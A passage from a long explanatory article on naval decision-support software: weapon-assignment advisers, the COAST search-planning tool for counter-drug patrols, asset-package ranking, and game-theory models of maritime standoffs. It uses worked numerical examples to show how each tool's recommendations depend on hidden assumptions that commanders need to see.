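| Both on threat 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 11.5 | 10 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10.5 |

The program recommends splitting the resources when the assigned values are 10 and 6, but putting both on threat 1 when the values are 10 and 2, even though the missiles, the radar picture and the probabilities are the same. As with the drifting ship, a commander needs to see the assigned values as well as the recommendation.

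The first resource should go to threat 1 in either case, since it cuts the expected loss there from 10 to 3. A second resource on threat 1 saves only another 2.1, while on threat 2 it saves half of that threat's value, so the advice switches when threat 2 is worth 4.2. A display could show this as "one on each, unless threat 2 is worth less than 4.2". An officer could use it quickly if the crew had agreed beforehand what the numbers meant.

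The advice also depends on the probabilities. If both resources are only half as effective as the program assumes, with chances of 0.35 and 0.25, the expected loss under the first set of values is 11.0 for splitting them and about 10.2 for putting both on threat 1. The advice reverses because an unreliable weapon needs a second shot more often. Navies have a record of overestimating their weapons, so this kind of error is fairly likely.

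The public descriptions of SYCOIEA don't explain how it values threats or whether it uses this formula. The government wrote that SYCOIEA identifies "the nearest threat and how best to deal with it". That may just be loose wording for a press release, but the nearest threat is often not the most dangerous one.

### Solving the problem quickly

If one ship has five resources and faces five threats, there are 3,125 possible assignments, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. But the number grows very fast, and Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the original formula for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes.

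Faster methods choose a complete package of weapons for each target rather than deciding on one weapon at a time. There are too many possible packages to list, so the program starts with a few and adds new ones only if they could reduce the expected loss. Pytlak and colleagues used one such method to solve a test with 400 weapons and 400 targets in 2.25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

On the smallest test Pytlak and colleagues report, with five weapons and five targets, one method found a plan with an expected loss of 43.1, while another, which approximates the formula with straight lines, returned 87.6. They attribute minor differences between the methods to that approximation, but here one result is about twice the other, which could be due to a bug or a misprint. In either case, a program for a single ship has time to check every possible plan for a problem this small, and should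 do so before showing an officer the answer.

### What the static model leaves out

The static model assigns every resource at once, but a crew with enough time can fire, see the result, and fire again. In the example with values of 10 and 6, suppose the ship uses one resource on threat 1, then uses the second on threat 2 if the first succeeds or on threat 1 again if it fails. The expected loss is 4.8, compared with 6.0 for the best static plan. If a missile arrives 40 seconds after it appears, the crew may not have time to see the first result before firing again.

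The model also does not account for later attacks. With values of 10 and 2, it recommends using both resources on threat 1. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that another threat identical to threat 1 will follow. Using both resources now leaves an expected loss of 2.9 from the present attack and 4.0 from the next, or 6.9 in total. Using one on threat 1 and keeping the other gives 5.0 plus 1.2, or 6.2. Keeping one is better whenever the chance of a second attack is above 30 per cent, but the static model cannot recommend this because it must use every resource.

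The model also assigns no value to remaining stocks. Pytlak and colleagues write that "no one fires everything they have for economic reasons". Warships also have a tactical reason to hold missiles back, since they generally can't reload their large missile launchers without going into port. A captain therefore needs to see how many missiles the recommended plan would leave, and what the staff expect to face before the ship can reload.

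Dynamic models handle some of this by planning over several time intervals. Finding the best response to every possible outcome is impractical, because each added threat doubles the number of combinations of threats that could survive. Pytlak and colleagues instead make a plan from the current picture, carry out only its first step, check which threats remain, and plan again. This method still plans only against threats already detected. They also review an older, more general version of the problem, in which the defender also decides how many weapons to save for future attacks. Approximate methods have taken several hours on problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets.

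The static model also ignores doubt about identity. It treats everything on its list as hostile, so it includes no penalty for hitting the wrong aircraft. Multiplying a threat's value by the probability that it is hostile would not add one. Suppose an aircraft would cause a loss of 10 if it attacked, and has an 80 per cent chance of being hostile and a 20 per cent chance of being an airliner. Its adjusted value is 8, which moves it down the list, but a ship with a resource to spare would still fire at it.

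The answer changes if the program also counts the destruction of an airliner as a loss of 100. Holding fire has an expected loss of 8. Firing a weapon with a 0.7 chance of hitting has an expected loss of 16.4, made up of 2.4 from the possible attack and 14 from the possible airliner. Someone has to choose the figure of 100, and the commander should know what it is. The Vincennes crew's mistaken F-14 label would also have raised the 80 per cent figure before the calculation began.

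Finally, neighbouring ships can waste resources if each one solves the problem alone. If two ships with one resource each face the two threats worth 10 and 6, each ship's program would assign its resource to threat 1, where it saves 7, rather than threat 2, where it saves 3. The expected loss with both resources on threat 1 is 6.9. If the ships coordinated and assigned one resource to each threat, it would be 6.0.

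### What happened after 2021

Roke had said that lessons from the trial would support a version of STARTLE that the Navy could deploy. STARTLE's product page, still online in November 2025, cited successful sea trials but no adoption by the fleet. The last public mention of SYCOIEA appears to be in CGI (2022), an overview of the company's space, defence and intelligence work. Either tool could have continued in secret, or its code could have gone into another product.

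Royal Navy ships already had some software for this job. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation, lists threat evaluation and weapon assignment among the functions of the fleet's combat management systems, which BAE Systems is maintaining and modernising under a £285 million contract. But newer algorithms seem to have stayed in research. In May 2025, four years after the trial, Dstl's *Transforming the Royal Navy’s electromagnetic warfare capabilities* gave "novel threat evaluation and weapon assignment algorithms" as an example of technology at a lower level of readiness.

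The same Dstl account describes a more modest use of automation, in a programme that will fit new electronic warfare equipment to 21 ships, with the first capability due in 2027. Dstl has created a standard digital description of the ships' electronic defences, such as decoys, so that software can allocate them automatically. This seems a sensible place to start, because if the software mistakes a harmless aircraft for a threat, the ship wastes a decoy rather than firing a missile that may kill everyone on board.

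The Royal Navy's larger ambition is Force Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment, software that would allocate sensors and weapons across a group of ships. *Royal Navy articulates vision for Future Air Dominance System* (Scott) describes it as one of two main parts of the Navy's planned air defence system that still needed development. The other was a new destroyer, the Type 83, which the Ministry of Defence cancelled on 29 June 2026. Cost models had put the destroyer at more than £2.5 billion a ship. The Navy now plans to spread the destroyer's work over crewed ships and large uncrewed vessels, according to *RN abandons Type 83 destroyer plan in favour of Hybrid Navy pivot* (Scott, 2026). This makes the allocation software more important, because one vessel may detect a missile that another has to shoot down.

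The U.S. Navy has been pursuing a similar idea with its Integrated Combat System, a single set of software for all its ships. Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, reported that the ships' combat systems would jointly choose the best course of action based on each ship's position and remaining munitions. That would fill two of the gaps in the single-ship model. The system was still a concept then, however, and Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, the director of surface warfare, expected it to take two or three years to become a formal programme.

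The British plan would also change the operator's job. In 2021 the crew decided whether to follow the software's advice. Commodore Michael Wood, who ran the air defence programme, told a conference in May 2025 that the new software should let a person sit "on the loop" and "veto engagements but not be part of the problem", according to Naval News' *Royal Navy details ambitions for FADS programme, Type 83 destroyer*. Wood expected this to improve the chance of each interception and use fewer missiles. These were still aims, as the software's outline business case was not due until about April 2027.

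Wood wants the software to handle dozens of missiles arriving at almost the same time. If 24 appear 40 seconds away, an operator who reviews every engagement has less than two seconds for each. The operator's veto is then likely to be a formality, unless the commander has already checked the threat values and decided which kinds of track the software may engage without approval.

A group of ships also needs working communications to share one plan. John Babick argues in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* in July 2026 that a destroyer's second-in-command should ask of any onboard AI, "Will it work when the satellite link drops?" In the two-ship example, if the ships lost the link between them, both resources would go to threat 1 again. Each ship's display would still show a recommendation that was correct for that ship alone, so it should also warn the crew that the calculation no longer includes the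 other ship.

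## COAST: where to send patrol ships and aircraft

The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory has been developing the Courses of Action Simulation Tool (COAST) to help officers hunt drug smugglers. It takes a map of where smugglers are likely to be and recommends where aircraft should search and where ships should wait. SYCOIEA, the Royal Navy's weapon adviser, started with missiles that a ship's radar had already found, but officers hunting smugglers often have nothing on radar. They may have a report that a boat will leave the Colombian coast this week, a weather forecast, and a few ships and aircraft to cover a very large sea.

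COAST is intended for Joint Interagency Task Force South, the U.S. government body that detects and tracks drug shipments from South America. *Analyzing Maritime Transportation of Illegal Drugs from South America* (Atkinson, Kress and Szechtman, 2015) estimates from unclassified data that about 57 shipments leave by sea each month. Most travel in go-fasts, small powerboats that finish the trip in a day or so, so only about 2.5 smuggling vessels are at sea at any time, in an area of more than 42 million square miles. The estimate is rough. Some crews reportedly stop by day and hide under a blue tarpaulin, and if this halved every vessel's average speed, the number at sea would double to about five.

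The Naval Research Laboratory's COAST is separate from two other programs with the same name. Larsen and Herman's 1994 Course-Of-Action Selection Tool scored options that planners typed into it, and had no map or model of the sea. Charles River Analytics, an American company, announced a Course of Action Analysis Support Tool for missile defence.

### From intelligence and weather to a map

COAST's methods come from earlier work on Somali piracy. By 2011 the Naval Oceanographic Office was sending American, European and NATO forces a daily chart that scored how well conditions in each part of the sea suited pirates. Waves and currents made up 90 per cent of the score and past attacks the rest (Hansen, Jacobs and colleagues, *Information Domination*, 2011). Sea conditions deserved a large weight because pirates used small skiffs and, according to records from January 2007 to July 2010, waves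 strongly affected their attacks. But two calm patches of sea could get nearly the same score even if a pirate gang was based near only one of them.

The laboratory's replacement, the Pirate Attack Risk Surface, simulates a pirate skiff that leaves its base, travels to a waypoint, hunts for merchant ships and goes home. Nobody knows the real base, speed or hunting ground for certain, so the program runs the trip tens of thousands of times with different values. This produces millions of possible positions, and the share that falls in each cell of the map is the estimated chance that a pirate is there. When a real sighting comes in, the program gives more weight to the simulated trips that fit it. To estimate the risk of an attack, it combines the chance that a pirate is present with the chances that a vulnerable merchant ship is in sight and that the sea is calm enough to attack.

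Hansen and colleagues expected the intelligence to be incomplete or wrong, so they added an "intelligence inadequacy" term based on long-term records. Without it, large areas would have a probability of exactly zero, which no later sighting could raise, because updating multiplies the old probability by a factor based on the new evidence. They concede that the term makes the method less rigorous in theory. Its size is also a judgement that can change where ships are sent, and a commander can't see that judgement on the finished map.

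COAST needs a similar map for smugglers, called a probability-of-activity map, which gives the estimated chance that a sought vessel is in each cell of sea. *A probabilistic model of illegal drug trafficking operations in the Eastern Pacific* describes a model that turns intelligence reports into a map that changes over time, and works out departure times, waypoints and speeds to fit the map. Campos (2014), in *An analysis of mathematical models to improve counter-drug smuggling operations*, linked a map of this kind to a program that plans searches. Campos's algorithm for converting one program's output into the other's input gave excellent results in most cases but poor ones in some, so an officer using it would want to know when to expect poor results.

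### Choosing a search box

In *Dynamic asset allocation approaches for counter-piracy operations* (2012), An, Ayala and colleagues proposed an add-on to the pirate map for deciding where to send ships and aircraft. They called it a tool for human planners and demonstrated it on a hypothetical scenario. In *Dynamic Resource Management and Information Integration for Proactive Decision Support and Planning* (2015), Mishra, Sidoti and colleagues set out the mathematics for both piracy and smuggling. COAST's software may differ in its details.

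A search aircraft usually flies one mission a day, inside a rectangular box. Mishra and colleagues estimate its chance of finding the target as:

$$P = \sum_{g} p_g \left(1 - e^{-\frac{w v \tau}{a n}}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p_g$ is the probability that the target is in cell $g$, taken from the map, and the sum runs over the cells in the box.
- $w$ is the sweep width, the width of the strip in which the aircraft can effectively detect the target.
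- $v$ is the aircraft's speed.
- $\tau$ is the time it spends searching, not counting the flight there and back.
- $a$ is the area of one cell.
- $n$ is the number of cells in the box.

The exponential comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman helped develop for the U.S. Navy during the Second World War. The aircraft sweeps an area of $wv\tau$, and dividing this by the area of the box, $an$, gives the coverage, $c$. A coverage of 1 would find every target in the box if the aircraft never searched the same water twice, but the formula assumes that the swept strips fall at random and partly overlap. If the swept area is cut into $m$ small pieces and these are scattered at random over the box, each piece misses the target with probability $1 - c/m$. All of them miss with probability $(1 - c/m)^m$, which approaches $e^{-c}$ as the pieces get smaller. A coverage of 1 therefore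 finds the target 63 per cent of the time, and a coverage of 2 finds it 86 per cent.

In an invented example, the task force is looking for one smuggler. Each cell measures 10 by 10 nautical miles. An aircraft with a sweep width of 5 nautical miles searches at 200 knots for two hours, so it sweeps 2,000 square nautical miles, or 20 cell-areas. It can search a small box or a larger one that contains it:

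| | Small box | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 10 | 40 |
| Probability that the smuggler is inside | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Coverage | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding a smuggler who is inside | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Overall chance of finding the smuggler | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The program recommends the small box, even though the smuggler is more likely to be in the large one. This recommendation depends on the small box's probability of 0.5, which came from a model of a boat that nobody has seen. If the intelligence is right about the wider region but less precise than it looks, the large box's probability is still 0.8 but the small box's is less than 0.5. The large box is the better choice if the small box's true probability is below about 0.36. That threshold is the overall chance of detection in the large box (0.31) divided by the chance of detecting the smuggler in the small box if he is there (0.86).

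The commander should see this threshold. Someone who reads "search the small box, unless the chance that the boat is there is below 0.36" can ask the intelligence officer whether the estimate of one in two could really be one in three. The colours on the pirate map are a poor substitute because Hansen and colleagues stretched the colour scale to make areas with very low probabilities stand out. This suits a general warning but makes it hard to judge whether one cell is twice as likely as another.

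The advice also depends on the sensor, so a more capable aircraft may need different orders even with the same map. If rough seas halve the sweep width, the small box gives 0.32 and the large one 0.18, and the threshold falls to 0.28. If the aircraft can instead sweep 40 cell-areas, the large box is slightly better, at 0.51 against 0.49 for the small one.

### Placing ships and planning again

Ships are much slower than aircraft, so the counter-piracy method places them according to how quickly they can respond. Mishra and colleagues typically allow 30 minutes to stop an attack, including 10 minutes to launch a helicopter if the ship carries one. For example, taking invented speeds, a 24-knot ship can reach an attack 12 nautical miles away in that time. If it carries a 120-knot helicopter, the ship covers 4 miles before the launch and the helicopter covers another 40, which extends the reach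 to 44 miles. When several ships can reach the same cell, the program multiplies together their chances of failing to stop an attack there, as in the weapon assignment formula. It then multiplies the result by the probability of an attack in that cell and adds up the values for all the cells.

As printed, the formula treats an attack as certain to be stopped if it is within the ship's radar range and no more than twice as far away as help can travel in time. The ship without a helicopter would get full credit for an attack 20 miles away, although it could travel only 12 miles in the time available. This may be a mistake Mishra and colleagues made in adapting the earlier model. If the software uses the same formula, it overrates ships without helicopters.

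The measure used to choose where ships go also matters. West, an analyst in Australia's defence research organisation, compared ways of positioning counter-piracy ships. When some areas were riskier than others, maximising the probability that a ship could respond worked better than minimising its average or maximum distance from the places it might have to reach. The measures performed about equally well when the risk was the same everywhere.

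Against pirates, the method positions the slow ships first, then divides the remaining sea into search boxes for aircraft. Against smugglers, it reverses the order, because planners can reassign aircraft more often. A later version moves ships towards the areas aircraft are patrolling and prioritises those where detection is most likely. This makes sense for smuggling, since a ship can't intercept a smuggler's boat until someone has found it.

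The program chooses ship positions for several periods ahead, each lasting between 1 and 24 hours. The ships carry out only the first period of the plan. When a new map arrives, the program plans again, using the old plan as a starting point. The later periods still matter because a ship's position today limits where it can be tomorrow, especially if bad weather slows it down. Pytlak and colleagues' air defence method works the same way, but over a much shorter time.

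Replanning is useful after an unsuccessful search. If the aircraft in the example searches the small box and finds nothing, and the smuggler hasn't moved, the chance that the boat is in the small box falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The chance that it is in the large box falls only from 0.8 to 0.65. A second search of the same length would have a 0.10 chance of success in the small box and 0.25 in the large one, so the advice changes to searching the large box. The original plan would not have included this change, because the method plans the later steps as if nobody would learn anything new before they began.

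Smugglers also keep moving between map updates. A go-fast boat travelling at 25 knots covers 600 nautical miles in 24 hours, and Atkinson and colleagues put the average eastern Pacific route at 750. A map updated daily may stay the same for most of a voyage.

Frequent replanning can also waste a slow ship's time, so before accepting a change, a commander should see how much better the new plan is than continuing with the old one. A gain of one percentage point is probably within the map's margin of error.

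### Why the plans are approximate

The number of possible plans is enormous. Suppose each of six ships can choose among nine positions a day. Over three days, each ship has 729 possible routes, and together they have about 150 quadrillion combinations. Aircraft add to the problem, since each could be assigned any of the 44,100 rectangles in a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Mishra and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method can guarantee the best answer to every case in a manageable time as the problem grows.

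For ships, COAST uses a Gauss-Seidel method, which improves one ship's route while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next ship, and repeats. This is quick, but it can stop at a plan that no single ship can improve even though two ships would do better by swapping places. COAST combines this method with rollout, which judges a possible move today by simulating the remaining days with a simple rule and adding up the results. This takes much less computation than finding the best continuation for every move.

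For aircraft, the program grows each search box separately, keeping it rectangular, and then matches boxes to aircraft. In the two-box example, restricting the search to rectangles lowers the chance of success only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.43. An aircraft free to divide its effort in any way would spend about 85 per cent of its time in the small box and the rest elsewhere in the large one.

*Context-Aware Dynamic Asset Allocation for Maritime Surveillance Operations* reports that rollout methods found effective allocations within seconds. This speed is mainly useful to planners, who can change the map or the weather, rerun the program, and see when its recommendations change.

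Researchers have treated related search problems as routing problems since at least the late 1990s, according to *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning* (2026). The paper's newer approach, deep reinforcement learning, trains a program by trial and error to plan routes that cover an area. This could improve routes across a given map but would not make the map more accurate.

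### What the 2023 evaluation measured

In the master's thesis *Evaluation of Courses of Action Simulation Tool*, written at the Naval Postgraduate School, Riley (2023) measured how much COAST's approximations worsen its plans. Riley built a separate model that finds an optimal plan and compared its recommendations with COAST's. On average, COAST came within 22 per cent of the optimal number of expected detections when there was one target, and within 16 per cent when there were two. If the best plan would detect one smuggler on average, a plan 22 per cent worse would detect 0.78.

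This is a respectable result for a fast method, and the scenarios were large enough to be realistic, since only two or three smuggling vessels may be at sea at once. The result also suggests that the task force could use an exact method for cases of this size, if that method runs quickly enough.

Some plans can be much worse than the average, however. Warner (2022) compared optimised search plans with existing rules of thumb in a different military simulation. The optimised plans improved search coverage by 54.6 per cent on average, but the median improvement was only 22.8 per cent, so some of the rule-of-thumb plans must have been very poor. A commander considering COAST's advice would want to know its worst results as well as its average.

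Riley's comparison does not test whether the map is right. Expected detections depend on the probabilities that go into the calculation, so a plan can score well and still send an aircraft to the wrong place. An error in the map can easily matter more than the gap that Riley measured. In the two-box example, if the map is right, choosing the wrong box reduces the chance of finding the smuggler by 27 per cent, from 0.43 to 0.31. If the small box's true probability is 0.2, following the map reduces that chance by 45 per cent, from 0.31 to 0.17.

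Simulations by Mishra and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the map. They compared a map with the same probability everywhere, a map of historical smuggling routes, and a map based on intelligence about particular shipments. Historical routes increased the expected number of interceptions by 884 per cent over the uniform map, and specific intelligence increased it by 1,445 per cent. These increases are so large mainly because they are measured against a uniform map, which no planner would start with. It is more useful to compare the other two maps, and specific intelligence improved on historical routes by roughly 50 per cent.

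That comparison also suggests how much a ship loses when its communications fail. Avvari, Sidoti and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic asset allocation for counter-smuggling operations under disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth environment*, propose using maps of historical routes when the current map is missing or out of date. If the 50 per cent figure holds, using historical maps would lose about a third of the expected interceptions. A historical map is still far better than none, but the display should show the crew when it has switched to one.

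Riley counts smugglers detected, but a commander may care more about the amount of cocaine. Atkinson and colleagues assume that a go-fast carries 1 tonne and a semi-submersible, a vessel that travels mostly below the surface, carries 5. A search with a 0.4 chance of finding a go-fast detects more vessels on average than one with a 0.1 chance of finding a semi-submersible, but less cocaine (0.4 tonnes compared with 0.5). Avvari and colleagues report both measures, which is better than leaving one implicit in the objective function.

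Another approach is to show planners the trade-offs and let them choose. In *Asset Network Planning*, Grasso, Braca and colleagues tested a counter-piracy planner that balanced surveillance risk, area covered and cost. It produced a set of plans, none of which could be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. In their test off the Horn of Africa, six simulated frigates covered only about a tenth of the region at a time, so where they were sent mattered a great deal. Comparing several plans takes longer than reading a single recommendation, but a headquarters planning the next day's patrols has time to do it.

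No published study appears to compare COAST's plans with those the task force's own staff would make from the same intelligence. A commander would want this comparison most, because experienced planners may already know which routes smugglers favour and which intelligence sources exaggerate. Riley's abstract describes the task force as already successful at its mission, so COAST has to improve on a competent staff's plans, not just on a uniform map.

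There is little public evidence that COAST is in use. *Context-Aware Dynamic Asset Allocation for Maritime Interdiction Operations* (2017) stated that Joint Interagency Task Force South had received the methods and was testing them. In 2023, Riley still described COAST as a system the laboratory "is developing". No later public account seems to show whether the task force uses COAST in daily planning.

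### Smugglers who change their routes

Smugglers change their routes in response to patrols. Atkinson and colleagues report that the eastern Pacific carried 72 per cent of the cocaine traffic in 2009, 53 per cent in 2011 and 59 per cent in 2012, and they attribute such shifts to traffickers adjusting to interdiction. The area that traffickers use also grew, from roughly 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017, according to the University of Alabama. Planners who rely on a map of last year's routes may therefore send patrols to places that smugglers have already left to avoid them.

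The historical records also mix confirmed shipments, including seizures, with suspected ones, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that some of the suspected shipments may never have existed. Seizures also happen where ships and aircraft are looking. A program that learns from them could keep recommending the same waters, where patrols would find some smugglers and appear to confirm its estimates. Occasionally sending a patrol to an area with a low estimated probability would test the map, although it would probably reduce the number of smugglers caught that day.

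Hansen and colleagues recognised in 2011 that extending their method from pirates to drug smugglers would require game theory. The Naval Postgraduate School has reported one attempt, in which Daniel Pfeiff, a Navy commander, modelled the search for semi-submersibles with an attacker and a defender. He briefed the task force on the model.

A live opponent is a harder test than a simulated one that follows a fixed route. In a naval exercise called SCOUT in July 2023, one team acted as a drug cartel and another as the military and police trying to catch it. The Office of Naval Research described "numerous unscripted 'cat-and-mouse' encounters" and said that organisers were reviewing the data for anything that could help the task force. Running COAST in such an exercise, with half the patrols following its advice and half following the staff's, would answer many of the questions that Riley's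 comparison left open.

### Offering planners several packages

COAST is used to decide where to search, but a fleet headquarters also has to decide which units should do each task. In March 2009 the Naval Postgraduate School ran an experiment on this second decision with human planners in a simplified maritime operations center. *Optimization-based decision support algorithms for a team-in-the-loop planning experiment* (Bui, Han and colleagues, 2009) describes the software. For each task, the software gave the future operations planners a list of the N best asset packages, where N might be three or five. An asset package is a group of units that can do the task together, such as a frigate, its helicopter and a patrol aircraft. The software compared each task's requirements with the units' capabilities and ranked the packages by how accurately each was expected to do the task.

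A list of packages is more useful than a single recommendation because the best package for one task may use a ship or aircraft that another task needs more. Suppose a frigate and a patrol boat have to cover two tasks. The frigate scores 0.9 on either task, while the patrol boat scores 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Sending the frigate to the first task and the patrol boat to the second gives a total of 1.3. Sending the patrol boat to the first task, where it is the second-best package, frees the frigate for the second and raises the total to 1.7. In later versions, Mishra and colleagues used rollout to check how each package would affect the tasks still waiting, then tried swapping the order of tasks to improve the plan.

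The planner may also have information that the program lacks, such as that the frigate's helicopter has been unreliable all week, and can then choose the next package on the list. But a list of five packages offers little choice if four of them contain the same frigate. The doctrinal test of distinguishability applies here too, and ranking packages by score doesn't ensure that they pass it.

The experiment also included software for the current operations staff, who might want to pull a ship off one task to deal with something new. A risk module helped them see how this would affect the task the ship left. In the example of the drifting cargo ship, the effect would be a gap in the fishery patrol.

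The 2009 experiment examined planning and the flow of information among three groups of staff. It was not designed to compare planners with and without advice, so it offers little evidence that N-best lists lead to better decisions. The designers had also used a scheduling program beforehand to make sure the available units could achieve the tasks to a set standard, whereas a real staff often has more tasks than its ships can do and must tell a superior which one to drop.

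In a real headquarters, the units also belong to different commanders. Mishra and colleagues simulated planners ranging from purely self-interested to willing to put other commanders' tasks ahead of their own. More cooperative planners handed more tasks and units to a central coordinator, which required more communication. The best compromise fell between treating all tasks as equally important and giving some priority to other commanders' tasks. A recommendation to borrow another task force's frigate should therefore include whether that force's commander has agreed.

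### Finding a boat and identifying it

The detection formula assumes that an aircraft recognises the smuggler when it sees one. McCray (2017), in *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, studied searches in which harmless objects look like the target and the searcher has to identify each one in a second stage. Fishing boats pose this problem for a patrol aircraft. If the small box contains 12 of them and each takes five minutes to inspect, identification takes one hour of the two-hour search. The aircraft then sweeps 10 cell-areas instead of 20, and its chance of finding the smuggler drops from 0.43 to 0.32.

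A probability map shows how likely a smuggler is to be in an area, but it cannot identify which boat is the smuggler because it applies equally to every boat there. In this example, the chance that a smuggler is in the small box is 0.5, but there are also 12 innocent boats. If the aircraft's crew pick one boat with no other information about it, the chance that it is the smuggler is about 4 per cent. Even if a smuggler were certain to be in the box, the chance would be only 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent.

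Evidence about the boat itself can change this probability. If 80 per cent of smugglers and 5 per cent of other boats travel at high speed without lights, seeing a boat do this raises the chance that it is the smuggler from 4 to 39 per cent. That is a good reason to send a ship for a closer look, but the boat is still more likely to be innocent. An officer who used the map's 0.5 as the starting probability for this particular boat would wrongly calculate 94 per cent.

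The published methods assume that a ship will intercept a suspect vessel and its crew will board and investigate. Diálogo Américas describes how the task force tracked a go-fast boat near Colón, Panama, and guided Panamanian forces to it, who seized 799 kilograms of cocaine. If a vessel is only fishing, the boarding party can let it go, so a false alarm wastes time and fuel and may frighten the fishing crew.

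The U.S. military now also attacks suspected drug boats. *After killing hundreds in boat strikes, US military expands campaign on land* (Janetsky and Debre, 2026) reports that the campaign has killed hundreds of people. In August 2026, *SOUTHCOM Conducts First Drug Boat Strike Under New Task Force* (South, 2026) reported the first strike by a new counter-cartel task force, on an alleged drug boat. The published work on COAST predates this campaign and does not connect the tool to it. A probability high enough to justify sending an aircraft to search a box is far too low to justify firing on a boat inside it. If a headquarters uses the same map for both decisions, the officer considering a strike needs a separate estimate for that boat, with the evidence behind it and the number of other boats nearby.

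## A standoff at sea modelled as a game

Smugglers and patrols react to each other, so the search for smugglers is a game in the mathematical sense. A planner that uses game theory works out how the other side could respond to each plan, as the red cell does in a staff wargame.

A red cell has time to play only a few responses. Under the U.S. Naval War College handbook, the commander decides which enemy courses of action each plan must be tested against. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine treats the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action as among the most important parts of an intelligence estimate.

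### The likeliest response and the most dangerous one

In an invented example, a frigate has to pass some disputed islands. It can take the direct channel, which would show that the channel is open to shipping, or an outer route that the other side's patrol ship cannot reach in time. The patrol ship can shadow the frigate or block the channel. Each cell gives the frigate's payoff first, meaning how much its side values the result, and then the patrol ship's:

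| | Patrol ship shadows | Patrol ship blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct channel | 10, 0 | −40, 6 |
| Outer route | 5, 0 | 5, −2 |

The direct channel is the best plan against shadowing, scoring 10 to the outer route's 5, but it scores −40 against a block. If the intelligence staff put the chance of shadowing at 80 per cent, the direct channel is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 on average, and the outer route is worth 5. The direct channel is the better choice only if the chance of a block is below 10 per cent. Planning only against the most likely response therefore gives the wrong answer here, even though the staff identified that response correctly. Planning only against the most dangerous response is too cautious, because the frigate would never use the channel, however unlikely a block was.

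This calculation treats the 80 per cent as fixed, but the patrol ship's captain also chooses, and does better by blocking the channel if the frigate is likely to use it and leaving it open if the frigate is likely to take the outer route. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own plan. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because one of the captains would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, both captains choose at random, with the frigate taking the channel one time in four and the patrol ship blocking it one time in ten. At those rates, each captain's two options give the same average payoff (5 for the frigate and 0 for the patrol ship), so neither gains by changing.

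Choosing a route at random makes sense for ships that repeat a trip, though a ship that passes only once has less to gain from being unpredictable. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, worked with the U.S. Office of Naval Research on a game in which one side picks a route and the other picks links to attack. Fixed routes did badly in their tests, even those designed with an attacker in mind, because an opponent who knows the route can prepare for it.

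### Four vessels and a hostility score

The fullest public example of a naval standoff modelled as a game is *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield, 2019), a study funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It models a confrontation in the South China Sea in which a blue ship tries to sail freely while a red warship, a red security vessel and a red auxiliary vessel try to obstruct it. The auxiliary vessel's moves include throwing out fishing nets.

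They play in rounds. In each round all four choose a move at the same time, from between 7 and 10 available to each. Every move has a hostility score and a chance of success, which may depend on whether the other side chose a move that counters it. Some examples:

| Vessel | Move | Hostility | Success if countered | Success if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red warship | Shoulder the blue ship (push it off course) | 25 | 15% | 30% |
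| Red security vessel | Move around the blue ship's stern | 15 | 5% | 15% |
| Red auxiliary vessel | Cross the bow | 45 | 3% | 3% |
| Blue ship | Shoulder the warship back | 30 | 20% | not given |

If neither Blue nor Red wins a round, the game adds the hostility of all four moves to a running total and the vessels play again. An armed clash begins when the total reaches 300. If the vessels kept choosing the four moves in the table, each round would add 115, and the clash would begin after the third round unless one side won first. A win is worth 100, a loss −100, and a clash −200 to everyone.

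This is a stochastic game, which is played in rounds, with the players' choices and chance together deciding the next situation. The situation is just the hostility total, so the game has only 303 states: the 301 totals from 0 to 300, a Blue win and a Red win.

The states are so simple that they leave out much of what a captain would look at, including where the ships are. They also don't record which moves the players have already used. The list of moves allows a bridge-to-bridge radio call only once and an increase in speed only twice, but without that record the solved game seems unable to enforce those limits.

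The moves, scores, probabilities and payoffs all came from discussions with a single unnamed domain expert, and the researchers report no comparison with records of real encounters. The payoff of −200 deserves the most scrutiny, because it makes an armed clash only twice as bad as losing a standoff. Suppose the total is close to 300, and Blue can either accept defeat or try a move that wins 55 per cent of the time and otherwise starts a clash. (The expert gave one of Blue's most hostile moves that success rate.) The move has an expected payoff of 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 200 = −35, which is better than the −100 for accepting defeat. But a government that thought a clash more than about three and a half times as bad as losing would prefer to accept defeat.

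### How the program solves the game

The program works towards an equilibrium in four steps:

1. It sets the value of every hostility total to zero for every player.
2. It solves the single round at each total, using those values for whatever would come next.
3. It works out what the resulting plans would earn each player from every total to the end of the game, and takes these results as the new values.
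4. It repeats the second and third steps, 25 times in the published tests.

The second step uses a method called fictitious play. Each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of what the others have done so far, and blends it into its own average:

$$s^t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right) s^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\, b^t$$

Here $s^t$ is the player's plan after $t$ tries and $b^t$ is its latest best reply. The fourth reply, for example, makes up a quarter of the plan.

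The program has to solve 300 rounds, each with between 2,401 and 10,000 combinations of moves. It can solve the rounds separately, so the researchers ran them in parallel on six cores of a laptop. They give no running time.

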